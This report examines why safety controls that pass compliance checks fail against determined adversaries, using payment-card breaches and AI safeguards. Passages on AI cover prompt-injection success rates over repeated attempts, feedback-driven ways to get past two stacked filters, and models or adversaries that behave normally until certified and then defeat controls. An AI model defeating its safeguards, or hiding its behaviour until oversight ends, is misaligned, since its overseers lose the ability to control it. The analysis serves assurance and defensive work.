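# Safety controls that meet regulatory mandates but fail against determined adversaries

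## Accidents, attacks and what a compliance finding shows

A safety control is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm. Examples include the PIN check in a cash machine, the locked cockpit door of an airliner, and the software that stops an AI model from explaining how to make a nerve agent. Governments, regulators and large customers often require such controls and have someone check that they are in place. A control can pass that check and prevent accidents for years, yet fail the first time somebody deliberately looks for a way to defeat it. This has happened with payment cards and at airports, nuclear plants and banks. It has also begun to happen at AI companies, now that laws and public commitments cover some of their safeguards.

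The word "safety" often covers both accidents and deliberate attacks. An accidental failure is harm that nobody is trying to cause, arising from error, malfunction or ordinary use. A determined adversary wants the control to fail, and can study it, learn from repeated attempts and choose the weakest point. Evidence that a control handles accidents may be of very little use in predicting how well it will withstand such a person.

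### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

The best-known name for the contrast between accidents and attacks comes from *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), by the Cambridge computer scientists Anderson and Needham. The paper is about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which machines identify each other and approve payments. Even protocols of two to five messages were hard to get right because a hostile opponent could alter the messages at will, and researchers kept finding errors in well-known ones, sometimes years after publication. Designers in effect had to program a computer that gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. Anderson and Needham called this "Satan's computer", in contrast to "Murphy's", which goes wrong at random. In his foreword to Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2001), the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote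 that engineers already had many programs able to withstand random failures, but that security was "another matter entirely".

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives an example in which Alice sends Bob a message with a checksum, a short number computed from the message. If noise on the line corrupts the message, Bob's own computation no longer matches the number he received, and he knows to discard it. But an attacker who changes the message on purpose can compute a new checksum for the altered text and send both, and Bob's check passes. The checksum works as designed but gives no protection against this attack. The usual remedy is a message authentication code, which a sender can compute only with a secret key.

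Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intent. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, defines safety as keeping a system from harming its surroundings and security as keeping hostile surroundings from harming the system. Tricking a chatbot into giving weapons advice fits both of Khlaaf's definitions, since the attack is on the system and the victims are outside it. Intent is the more useful criterion for judging controls because it determines how they have to be tested. Not everyone separates the two. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both, although *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) points out that technical standards already give safety and security different risk models, methods of analysis and types of evidence. In *For Policy's Sake*, a lawyer who comments on European AI rules complains that regulators often treat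 them as one category.

AI adds a case that is neither clearly an accident nor clearly an attack. In the Stanford lecture *AI Safety Part I*, Stamos (2026) sorts AI harms into those caused by the system by accident, by a human using it as a tool, and by the system itself pursuing the wrong goal. This report usually uses the term "model misbehaviour" for cases where an AI model defeats controls while pursuing its task, with no human attacker directing it. Nobody intends the harm, but a capable model can search for a gap in the controls and try again, much as an attacker would.

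### What an assessor checks

Any claim that a control is adequate depends on a threat model, a statement of who or what may cause harm, with what means, and what needs protection. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry for *threat modeling* covers both the attack and defence sides of a system. Leaving one item out of the model can be enough to make the whole design fail. Anderson and Needham describe a prepaid electricity meter that took tokens bought in a shop. The designers anticipated thieves and protected the value stored on the token, but they left the tariff code unprotected. Fraudsters could then make tokens that set the tariff to a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour, which kept a meter running almost for ever.

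A mandate is a requirement set by law, a regulator or a binding contract. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a contractual mandate that card brands impose on firms that handle card data. A compliance assessment checks whether an organisation meets a standard's written requirements. NIST defines an assessment of security controls as checking whether an organisation has put the controls in place correctly, whether they work as intended, and whether the result meets the system's security requirements. It defines testing a control as exercising it under specified conditions and comparing its actual behaviour with its expected behaviour. Those conditions could include an attack, but the definition does not require one.

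A fraud that Anderson and Needham recount shows how much such a test can miss. One of Britain's largest banks wanted its cash machines to keep working overnight, while its mainframes were busy, so it wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip and gave the machines the key. A tester with an ordinary card would have seen the machine accept the right PIN and refuse a wrong one. Then a criminal with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN and withdrew the victim's money. He taught others the trick, and at least two criminal trials followed before the bank moved to fully online processing. The fraud worked without breaking the encryption because nothing linked the PIN to the account number. Interbank standards call for that link, but the bank's older system did not have it.

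Assurance is evidence that gives outsiders justified confidence in a claim about safety or security. Standards writers already distinguish accidents from attacks. One of the definitions in NIST's *Security Assurance* entry lists "sufficient protection against unintentional errors" and "sufficient resistance to intentional penetration or by-pass" separately. A compliance finding is assurance that an organisation met certain requirements when it was checked. It provides assurance about attackers only to the extent that the requirements and the checks covered them. Khlaaf warns that loose use of compliance terms can give a "false sense of safety". This is most likely when readers mistake a finding about accidents for one about attacks, or the reverse.

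### One per cent, many times over

The gap can be put in numbers. Take a classifier, meaning a smaller AI system that inspects requests to an AI model and blocks those it judges dangerous. Suppose it misses 1% of dangerous requests, at random. Somebody who makes one dangerous request gets through 1% of the time. For someone who makes *K* independent requests, each with the same chance *p* of success, the chance of getting through at least once is

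$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If *p* is 1%, at least one of 100 tries succeeds about 63% of the time, and at least one of 300 tries succeeds about 95% of the time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) uses the same formula to show that the chance reaches about 60% after 90 tries, even though the filter is no worse on the last try than on the first. The paper adds that the formula may not apply to adaptive attacks or to requests that differ in difficulty.

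Measurements differ quite a lot from the formula. Most come from work on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI model reads, such as a web page or an email. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the security firm Gray Swan for an Anthropic model that newer ones have replaced. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's figures for several later models. The last column of the table below applies the formula to the one-attempt rate.

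| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

In every row, repetition helps the attacker, but by less than the formula predicts, probably because attempts resemble one another. If an attack has failed nine times on a well-defended task, the tenth try will probably fail too, while a poorly defended task tends to be breached early, and further attempts on it add nothing to the count. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that near-duplicate, independently sampled and adaptive attempts produce different curves, and recommends that testers fix the number of attempts in advance and report results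 along the way. Few developers do so, and when VentureBeat compared four of them in mid-2026, only Anthropic had published success rates by number of attempts.

An attacker who learns from each refusal can beat the independent-tries figure, so it is neither a forecast nor an upper limit. Treating the 1% as chance is a more basic problem. Khlaaf distinguishes hardware failures, which happen at measurable rates as parts wear out or break, from software failures, which have a definite cause in the design. A filter's blind spot is mostly like a software failure. An attacker who finds wording that gets past the filter once can probably use it again, and can pass it on to others. The success rate for anyone with that wording may then be close to 100%, even though the average over all dangerous requests is still 1%.

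### Two filters in a row

The natural response is to add a second layer. If two filters each miss 1% of dangerous requests and their errors are independent, together they miss one in 10,000. This multiplication is sound against random error, and it is a large part of why engineers like layers.

Multiplying the two filters' failure rates is valid only if the filters fail independently. Suppose each filter lets through 10,000 of a million different dangerous requests. If the two sets are unrelated, about 100 requests pass both filters. If the developers built both filters from similar data, the sets may overlap heavily, and in the extreme case all 10,000 pass both and the second filter adds nothing. An attacker also looks for requests that are likely to pass both filters, rather than drawing from the million at random.

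Feedback makes the search easier still. An attacker who can tell which filter blocked a request may be able to vary it until it passes the first filter, then keep what worked and vary the rest until it passes the second. If each filter lets through 1% of attempts, this takes about 200 tries on average, while multiplying the two rates implies about 10,000. The lower figure is the attacker's best case, because a change that gets the request past the second filter may cause the first to block it again.

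Test results also suggest that an added safeguard can be worthwhile and still fail against a persistent attacker more often than not. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the document of test results published with the model) covers attacks on the model as it operated a computer's graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

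### What a run of zero failures shows

Suppose instead that a tester draws 1,000 dangerous requests at random and the filter blocks every one. If the true miss rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^1000, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.3%. A higher miss rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such trials, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.3%. When there are no failures, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests. Drug researchers use the same shortcut when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the calculation and warns against concluding from "zero events detected" that a treatment does not cause the effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use as a regulatory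 requirement.

The 0.3% is a bound on how common failures are in the population the tester sampled, but it doesn't bound an attacker's chance of finding one. If one request in 100,000 gets through, a tester who draws 1,000 at random will see no failures 99% of the time and will be right that failures are rare. An attacker may still find them easily if, for example, the requests that get through are all in an obscure language that the attacker speaks.

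Using attacks as the 1,000 tests would help, but the bound would then cover only attacks like those tested. *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (2025) applies this reasoning to a technique for reading secrets from the traces a program leaves in a processor. A long run of failed attempts puts an upper bound on that technique's success rate under the test conditions, but a different technique needs its own tests.

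An informal experiment with an AI agent shows the same limit. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, gave the agent a secret file and an email address and invited strangers to extract the secret. Within three days 1,600 senders had written 4,000 emails, posing as administrators, auditors and the agent's own future self, and none had succeeded. The count later reached 6,000, for which the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate. That figure is impressive if future emails resemble the previous ones. Irarrázaval thought that most senders had made one-shot attempts, and that a patient attacker who built rapport over twenty exchanges would be more dangerous. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, also thought the result did not guarantee that the agent would withstand a more sophisticated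 attack.

A model that resists every attack in one setting may not do so in another. VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while in the graphical interface a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. More recently, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attack on Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent will encounter, which is doubtful, the rule of three would put the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate at about 2.3%.

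### The case for a minimum standard

Protection against accidents is still an important goal, because much of the harm in many fields has no clever opponent behind it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that many AI safety failures are accidents, with causes such as badly specified objectives or conditions that differ from those in training. Even among deliberate attackers, determined adversaries are often the exception. Anderson and Needham, citing surveys of banking systems and utility meters, reported that the great majority of actual security failures came from "opportunistic exploitation" of design and management blunders. A routine checklist that removes such blunders would have prevented many of those failures.

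Irarrázaval's experiment supports the same view, since the agent's defence consisted of a capable model and fifteen lines of plain instructions. The arithmetic also supports it, because someone who gives up after five tries would get past a filter with a 50% miss rate about 97% of the time, but past one with a 1% miss rate only about 5% of the time. Much of the benefit of minimum standards can come from stopping people like this, who are numerous and not very persistent.

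How reassuring a low miss rate is depends on whether the harm comes from many small incidents or a few large ones. Card fraud consists of many thefts, so a control that stops most of them prevents most of the loss. Where a single success could kill hundreds of people or more, a low miss rate on ordinary requests offers little reassurance, because average performance matters much less than whether the control stops the most capable attacker who is likely to try.

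### Four ways a compliant control can fail

When an attacker defeats a control that satisfied its mandate, the explanation usually lies in one of four places.

Like the checksum, the rule was written to address error and breakdown, so an organisation can comply fully without gaining any protection against deliberate attacks. Checking compliance more often doesn't help. The rule has to be rewritten with an attacker in the threat model.

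Even when a rule is meant to stop attackers, the assessor may check compliance without attacking the control. The assessor reads policies, interviews staff, inspects settings and confirms that the control responds correctly to expected inputs. A cash machine with the flaw described above could have passed such an assessment. The remedy is to have skilled people try to defeat the control. Nuclear regulators partly do this by setting a design basis threat, which describes the number, skills and equipment of the attackers a site must be able to defeat.

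Sometimes a control lapses after the check. Staff turn off an alarm that rings too often, or connect a new system that nobody has assessed, and the certificate is then accurate only for the day of the check, months earlier. An attacker may also wait until the check is over. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that no finite assessment can rule out an adversary who keeps everything looking normal until certification and acts afterwards. Only observation or restrictions that continue after certification can address this threat.

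The check itself may also have been false or careless. An assessor may have accepted records without examining the systems behind them, or the organisation may have misled the assessor. Better requirements would not fix this. The remedy is to supervise assessors and change who chooses and pays them. After a breach, it can be hard to tell whether the check was bad or the control lapsed afterwards, because in both cases investigators find that a control the report described as present is missing, and the organisation and its assessor have opposite interests in the answer.

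The card brands wrote their security standard to stop thieves, and aviation authorities wrote the rules for checkpoints and cockpit doors to stop hijackers and bombers. Few breaches under those rules therefore result from overlooking attackers. Most involve controls that assessors checked without simulating an attack, controls that lapsed after the check, or checks that were false or careless.

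## Payment-card breaches at companies assessed as compliant

The magnetic stripe on a payment card gives the same data every time a shop reads it, so a thief who copies the data can make a working counterfeit. PCI DSS sets out how shops, and the processors that pass their transactions to banks, must protect this data. It covers firewalls, passwords, encryption, software updates, monitoring and security testing. Thieves nevertheless stole card data from the grocery chain Hannaford Brothers, the processor Heartland Payment Systems and the retailer Target around the time assessors found each company compliant.

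### Who writes, checks and enforces the standard

Five card brands (American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa) founded the PCI Security Standards Council in September 2006 to replace their separate rules with a single standard. Robert Russo, who managed the Council, explained its role and the brands' role at a congressional hearing in March 2009, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2010). The Council writes the standard and approves the assessors, but it does not check individual companies and cannot fine them. The card brands enforce the standard, mostly through acquiring banks, which handle merchants' card payments. A company that fails to comply may have to pay fines or, in the extreme case, stop taking cards.

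How closely a company is assessed depends on its size. According to *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020), every merchant must fill in a self-assessment questionnaire and pass a quarterly remote scan by an approved scanning vendor. Merchants with more than 6 million card transactions a year also need an on-site audit, as do some of those with between 1 and 6 million. Most merchants are far too small to need an audit. The auditor, called a qualified security assessor, inspects network and database settings, examines software patches and interviews employees.

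The company under assessment hires and pays the assessor for the scan or audit, and it can switch to another assessor who is easier to satisfy. The acquiring bank has a similar conflict of interest. Park and Hastings (2025) point out in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* that the bank earns money from the merchants it has to discipline and may hesitate to punish them for fear of losing them. The Council began a quality-assurance programme for assessors in 2008, but its staff mainly reviewed written reports to confirm that the assessor had completed and documented every test.

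Russo told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the standard required companies to commission penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, periodically and after any significant change to their systems. Yvette Clarke, who chaired the hearing, thought the tests were far too infrequent. She wanted companies to attack their own systems continuously, because attackers were already doing so.

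### Hannaford and the exemption for private networks

Thieves installed malware on servers at every Hannaford store, and it copied magnetic-stripe data as customers paid. Hannaford was certified as compliant on 28 February 2008, one day after it learned, according to documents the committee obtained, that criminals were using card numbers stolen from its network.

The method exploited an exemption in the standard, which required companies to encrypt card data that they stored or sent over the internet but let them leave it unencrypted while it crossed a private network. Thieves who intercepted it there did not need to break into a database. Michael Jones, chief information officer of the craft retailer Michaels Stores, testified that his company encrypted card numbers on its private network anyway, because leaving them readable added needless risk. It then had to decrypt them before sending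 them to its bank, which would not accept encrypted transactions. Michaels had been asking for a change for three years.

Russo defended the exemption on grounds of cost. Merchants had told the Council that internal encryption would be extremely expensive, and none of the more than 350 organisations that commented on the standard in 2007 had asked for it. He also argued that a company following the rest of the standard "religiously" would not need internal encryption, because other controls would stop an intruder or at least raise an alarm. Jones replied that the software used against Heartland was so sophisticated that most scanning tools would have missed it, but that the thieves could not have read encrypted data.

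Jones has the stronger argument, at least where the adversary is determined. Monitoring works only if it detects the intruder, and an intruder can test malicious software against common anti-virus products before using it. Encryption still protects the data when monitoring fails, provided the thieves cannot get the keys. A company could therefore fully meet the standard's encryption rules and still leave its card data readable to anyone who got into its systems.

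### Heartland's eight-year-old web form

In 2009 Heartland was the fifth-largest payment processor in the United States, handling 4.2 billion transactions a year for more than 250,000 clients. Its chief executive, Robert Carr, described the breach at a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia workshop that August, and *Heartland Payment Systems* (Cheney, 2010) records his account.

The thieves got in through a web form whose code Heartland had written eight years earlier. They used SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text and badly written software runs them. Requirement 6 of the standard, on secure systems and applications, covers such flaws. Heartland's annual internal and external audits and its continuous monitoring had all missed this one. Assessors certified the company as compliant several times while the flaw was there.

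The first intrusion, in late 2007, reached only the corporate network, which was separate from the payment-processing network. The thieves spent almost six months getting from one to the other, hiding their activity and evading several anti-virus packages. They then installed a "sniffer", a program that records passing traffic, and collected card numbers, expiry dates and some cardholders' names. Requirement 5, on malicious software, and Requirement 10, on monitoring network access, both applied to this stage. The encryption rule was of little help because the thieves took the data as it passed through Heartland's own systems.

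Carr was particularly frustrated that the method was not new. He thought the industry should have understood the Hannaford attack within weeks, yet criminals used the same approach many times before Heartland discovered its own breach. He suggested that assessors and breach investigators were not sharing what they knew because of client confidentiality and competition between firms. Thieves could reuse a working method immediately, while the Council revised its standard every two years, although it could issue bulletins in between.

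Even after the breach came to light, specialist investigators needed six weeks to find out how the thieves had got in. That makes it less surprising that routine audits missed the flaw, but it also shows that passing those audits was weak evidence of security. Heartland lost half its market value immediately after the breach, and by August 2009 it had spent more than $32 million on legal fees, investigations, settlements and reserves for possible fines.

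### Target's contractor and its unanswered alarms

Target's assessor found it compliant in September 2013, about two months before thieves entered its network. The fullest official account is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). The committee's majority staff compiled it from press reports, testimony and outside analyses while Target was still investigating, so some details are tentative.

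The thieves started with Fazio Mechanical Services, a small refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania that logged in to Target's network for billing and project management. At least two months before the breach, they sent Fazio infected emails and stole its login details. Fazio reportedly relied on a free anti-malware program that did not provide real-time protection. The thieves entered Target's network on 12 November. Nobody has fully explained how they got from the billing system to the tills, but they tested their software on a few tills between 15 and 28 November and had infected most of Target's tills by the 30th. The software read card data from each till's memory, where the data was briefly unencrypted.

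On 30 November the thieves also began installing software on a Target server to carry the stolen data out. The company's intrusion-detection system sent urgent alerts each time they installed a version of this software, and its anti-virus software had flagged the same server around 28 November. Target's security team did not respond and had not allowed the detection system to delete suspicious software automatically. Data began leaving the network on 2 December. Target learned of the breach ten days later, when the US Department of Justice called.

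The committee's staff matched several of these steps to requirements in the version of the standard then in force. The last row of the table is based instead on what Visa told the 2009 hearing about the standard's monitoring requirements.

| Step | Relevant requirement | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Log in with the contractor's password | 8.3: two-factor authentication for remote access to payment networks | Target rarely asked minor contractors for a second factor, and the billing system was not part of the payment network |
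| Move towards the tills | 2.1: change or remove default accounts; 7.2: control every user's access | The thieves may have used a default account in a system-management program |
| Install software on the tills | 11.5: monitor critical system files for changes | The software spread to most tills within about two weeks |
| Send the data out | Monitor security logs and investigate anomalies | Staff did not act on the alerts |

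The first row shows a problem of scope. Target said in its annual report that the assessor had found "the portion of our network that handles payment card information" compliant. The contractor's billing system was outside that portion, so an assessor could have approved Target's authentication without examining the login that the thieves used. Heartland's thieves had also started outside the payment network. The PCI Security Standards Council's chief technology officer later acknowledged that some breaches begin in systems that nobody evaluated. A requirement for penetration tests at the boundaries took effect in February 2018.

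The thieves took details of about 40 million payment cards, along with names, addresses and other personal information for up to 70 million customers. *The Target Data Breach* (Weiss and Miller, 2014) gives the same figures. Experts disagreed about how much skill this took. An official at the Department of Homeland Security called the malicious software "incredibly sophisticated", while a McAfee director called it "absolutely unsophisticated and uninteresting". A basic version of the software cost around $2,000 on the black market. Patience and a willingness to look for the weakest way in may have mattered more than the software.

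### The claim that no compliant company has suffered a breach

The card industry says the companies in such cases were not compliant at the time of the breach. "We have never found a breached entity to have been in full compliance", Russo testified in 2009. Joseph Majka, head of fraud control at Visa, said much the same, and added that gaps in the companies' controls had been major contributors to every breach Visa had reviewed. Russo compared an assessment to a fire inspection in which the inspector finds working sprinklers and smoke detectors, but when the house burns down three months later, the sprinklers have no pressure and the detectors' batteries are dead.

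Companies do fall out of compliance after validation. Violino (2015) reports that, according to Verizon, a telecommunications company that also carries out PCI assessments, only 29% of organisations were still fully compliant less than a year after validation. In Network Computing's *Most Organizations Fall Short On PCI DSS, Verizon Reports*, a Verizon specialist said that compliance rises when the assessor arrives and then declines for the rest of the year. Target's unanswered alerts are consistent with such a lapse, one of the four ways of failing described earlier.

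However, a later lapse in compliance cannot fully explain the breaches at Hannaford or Heartland. Thieves were already inside Hannaford's systems when the company received its certificate, so either a compliant company had been breached or the certificate was wrong when issued. Heartland's web form had the same flaw on the day of every certification, so either the flaw was compatible with compliance or the assessors had missed a violation several times. Visa could still be right that Heartland had other gaps. But when the committee asked exactly how the company had fallen short, Russo answered in general terms, and Visa cited a confidentiality agreement and suggested asking Heartland.

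Vijayan (2015) summarises the Council's position as an argument that fully compliant companies cannot be breached, so any breached company must have been non-compliant. As stated, the argument is circular, because no breach could count as evidence against the standard if every breach proves non-compliance. It becomes a factual claim only if investigators can identify the violation without inferring it from the breach.

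Even then, finding a violation proves little, because almost every company has some. By Russo's count the standard had more than 225 requirements and 525 testing criteria. Suppose a diligent company keeps each of 225 requirements in order 99.5% of the time, and lapses occur independently. The chance that all of them are in order at a given moment is

$$0.995^{225} \approx 0.32.$$

An investigator examining such a company after a breach would find a problem about two times in three, whether or not the problem had helped the thieves. Investigators also have much more reason to keep looking than an assessor does, because they know a break-in occurred and the assessor's client expects a pass.

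Verizon announced in 2015 that none of the companies in the breaches it had studied was fully compliant when it was breached. Whether this shows that breached companies comply less often than others depends on how many breaches there were and how common full compliance was elsewhere. Of the companies that Verizon assessed in 2014, 20% were fully compliant at an interim check. If thieves had picked victims without regard to compliance, each victim would have had an 80% chance of being non-compliant, and the chance of 14 victims all being non-compliant would have been just under 5%. In 2012, when only 7.5% were fully compliant, it would have taken 39 victims to bring that chance below 5%. A handful of breaches with no compliant victim would therefore be very weak evidence of an association between non-compliance and breaches, whereas several dozen would be good evidence.

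Verizon's first compliance report, in 2010, made an earlier and more direct comparison. It found breached organisations 50% less likely to be compliant than a group described in eWeek's *Verizon* as a "normal population of PCI clients". The report drew on about 200 assessments from 2008 and 2009, and 22% of organisations were compliant when Verizon first examined them. If that was the normal rate and the rate among breached organisations was half that, or 11%, then by Bayes' rule a compliant organisation's risk of a breach was about 44% of a non-compliant one's.

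That would be a substantial benefit, but the calculation assumes the headline figure is accurate. The figure also seems inconsistent with the industry's claim, since a group with no compliant organisations would be 100% less likely to comply, not 50%. It may combine results for individual requirements, which would make the two statements compatible but the 44% meaningless. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the standard, because companies with good security staff probably comply more often and would suffer fewer breaches even without PCI DSS. Verizon also sells assessments, so it has an interest in the result. Overall, the evidence suggests that following the standard makes theft less likely, but it is much less informative about the value of holding a certificate.

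### A test shop with known flaws

Rahaman, Wang and Yao avoided the problem of judging compliance after a breach by building an online shop with known flaws. They adapted OpenCart, a program that real merchants use, and planted 35 violations of the standard in it. Six concerned the storage of card data and passwords, which a remote scanner cannot inspect. The guidelines required a merchant to fix 26 of the other 29 before receiving a certificate.

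The researchers then ordered scans from six commercial services, four of them approved by the Council, as a small merchant might. After each scan, they fixed only what the service required and ordered another, until the shop passed. They recorded which flaws remained. Scanners 1 and 4 used the same scanning infrastructure, so they share a row in the results.

| Service | Approved by the Council | Price | Flaws detected, out of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
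|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

The guidelines tolerated up to three of the remaining flaws. But the best service left seven flaws that a merchant must fix, including two openings for SQL injection, the method thieves had used to get into Heartland. None of the six services detected either opening, although both rated 9.8 out of 10 on the usual severity scale. All six certified a shop that still sent sensitive information over an unencrypted connection. Price was a poor guide to quality, since the most expensive service left more flaws than one costing less than a tenth as much.

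The scanners' failures are partly excusable because a scanner has to avoid disrupting a shop that is open for business, and a thorough search for SQL injection involves sending large numbers of abnormal requests. The Council confirmed this difficulty when the researchers reported their results. Attackers, however, have no reason to avoid disrupting the site. Four general-purpose web scanners also missed most of the flaws the researchers tested them on, so the weakness was not limited to the card industry.

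Poor detection tools do not explain every certificate issued in error. Some services reported that the shop's database was reachable from the internet, which the guidelines treat as an automatic failure, and issued a certificate anyway. Merchants who want to pass cheaply have an incentive to choose a lenient service, and small merchants who don't understand the reports may not realise that their service is lenient.

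Rahaman and colleagues also checked 1,203 live shopping sites, using 17 tests light enough not to disturb them. They found at least one violation on 94% of the sites and, on 86%, at least one that should have prevented certification. Their experiment shows that a passing scan means little for the many merchants who never have an audit. It did not cover the on-site audits that large companies undergo, so it cannot show how often those audits fail.

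### Compliance rates and weak enforcement

For more than a decade, Verizon has published the most widely cited compliance figures, which give the share of its assessed clients that met every requirement, generally at an interim check before final validation. Verizon (2015) gives the figures for 2012 to 2014, and Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017) gives those for 2016. Park and Hastings quote those from 2020 onwards.

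| Year | Fully compliant |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 7.5% |
| 2013 | 11.1% |
| 2014 | 20.0% |
| 2015 | 37.1% or 48.4% |
| 2016 | 55.4% |
| 2020 | 43.4% |
| 2022 | 32.4% |
| 2023 | 14.3% |

The 2015 entry has two values because Verizon (2016) gave 37.1% and the following year's summary gave 48.4%. With a difference that large, small changes in the figures may mean little. The sample consists of Verizon's clients, many of them large multinationals. A company that misses one requirement counts the same as one that misses fifty.

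Park and Hastings consider the drop to 14.3% temporary and attribute it to companies preparing for version 4.0 of the standard. The explanation is plausible. Verizon Business (2023) described the new version as the largest change since 2004, with 64 new requirements, and the old version was due to expire on 31 March 2024. A company could fall out of full compliance during such a change without becoming easier to breach. But the new version is a less convincing explanation for the earlier fall from 55.4% to 32.4% between 2016 and 2022.

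The results for Requirement 11, which covers security testing, are more worrying. It was the only one of the standard's twelve requirements for which compliance fell between 2013 and 2014, from 40% to 33%. Security Management's *Payment Problems Report Documents Struggle to Protect Card Data* cited Verizon's 2020 figures showing that barely half of companies met it. Companies have been neglecting this requirement more than almost any other, even though it is the one most likely to reveal what an attacker could do.

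All these rates are much lower than the card brands' own figures. In 2009 Majka told Congress that about 90% of large US merchants had validated their compliance, when Verizon was finding 22% of organisations compliant on first examination. The two figures cover different populations and measure different things. A company counted as validated once it passed, often after fixing problems the assessor had found. Verizon's figure is closer to the state of compliance a thief would have encountered on an ordinary day.

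Park and Hastings blame weak enforcement for the low rates. The Council does not publish a schedule of penalties, but industry sources put them at $5,000 to $100,000 a month, or at most $1.2 million a year. The largest merchants spent an average of almost $3 million on compliance in 2008, according to an estimate that Cheney quotes, so for some of them, paying the fines might have cost less than complying. A breach costs far more than either, as Heartland found. Losing the ability to take cards would be more serious still, but a bank is unlikely to impose that penalty on a large and profitable client.

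To support their argument, Park and Hastings compare PCI DSS with three sets of legal rules: the US health-privacy law HIPAA, and the European Union's cybersecurity directive NIS2 and data-protection regulation GDPR. They report "success rates" of 32% for PCI DSS, 92% for HIPAA, 70% for NIS2 and 87% for GDPR, and find that tougher enforcement goes with greater success. The four percentages measure different things. The PCI DSS figure is Verizon's rate for 2022. The NIS2 figure is the projected share of EU member states (19 of 27) that would have written the directive into national law by the end of 2025, so it concerns governments rather than companies.

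For HIPAA and GDPR the researchers had no measured rate, so they derived one from the number of penalties:

$$\text{success rate} = 1 - 10{,}000 \times \frac{\text{penalty cases}}{\text{organisations covered}}.$$

In 2022 there were about 22 HIPAA penalties among an estimated 2.5 to 3 million organisations, so the formula gives a success rate of 91% to 93%. This result depends on a multiplier of 10,000 that has no connection with compliance. A multiplier of 1,000 would give about 99%, and 100,000 would give between 12% and 27%. The formula also treats the absence of a penalty as evidence of compliance, so a regulator that never punished anyone would have a success rate of 100%. This makes the formula particularly unsuitable for testing whether stronger enforcement works. The paper also cites a 2019 study that measured compliance directly, with results much less favourable to GDPR. Only 42%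 of organisations could answer people's requests for their own data within the legal time limit.

The comparison therefore barely supports the claim that tougher laws produce higher compliance. The criticism of how the card industry enforces its standard does not depend on that comparison. A bank that profits from a merchant is a poor choice to supervise it, and customers have no easy way to find out which shops fail to comply. Park and Hastings recommend an independent authority and public disclosure rather than larger fines, which they fear would drive small businesses away from accepting cards. Disclosure would help only if the published findings were accurate, and the scanner experiment gives reason to doubt that they would be.

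### Chip cards and displaced fraud

David Hogan of the National Retail Federation told Congress that the whole approach was "little more than an elaborate patch". He thought it unrealistic to expect millions of shops to keep pace with professional hackers, and wanted the industry to stop leaving valuable data with shops. Retailers said they kept card numbers largely because their banks demanded proof of purchase whenever a customer disputed a charge. Majka replied that Visa did not require merchants to keep the numbers, but the retailers said they could lose the disputed amount if they could not find the transaction.

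Chip cards make stolen data less useful, so security depends less on every shop keeping that data safe. The chip holds a secret key that it uses to compute a new code for each transaction. A thief who records one transaction cannot compute the code for the next, and so cannot make a working copy of the chip. This protection does not depend on an assessor noticing a flaw in a shop's website.

In the three years after Britain began moving to chip cards, losses on card transactions fell by 67%, from £219 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007, according to UK Payments Association figures that Clarke quoted at the hearing. The size and timing of the fall make the chip the most likely main cause, though the figures do not prove that it caused the whole reduction. The United States was slower to change, partly because of the expense, which one consultancy estimated at more than $10 billion.

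Thieves adapted, however, by copying the magnetic stripes that British cards still carried for use abroad and using the counterfeits in countries whose terminals did not read chips. Domestic card fraud fell by 32% between 2006 and 2007, while counterfeit fraud affecting British customers rose by 46% overall. Clarke blamed countries, including her own, that had not yet adopted the technology.

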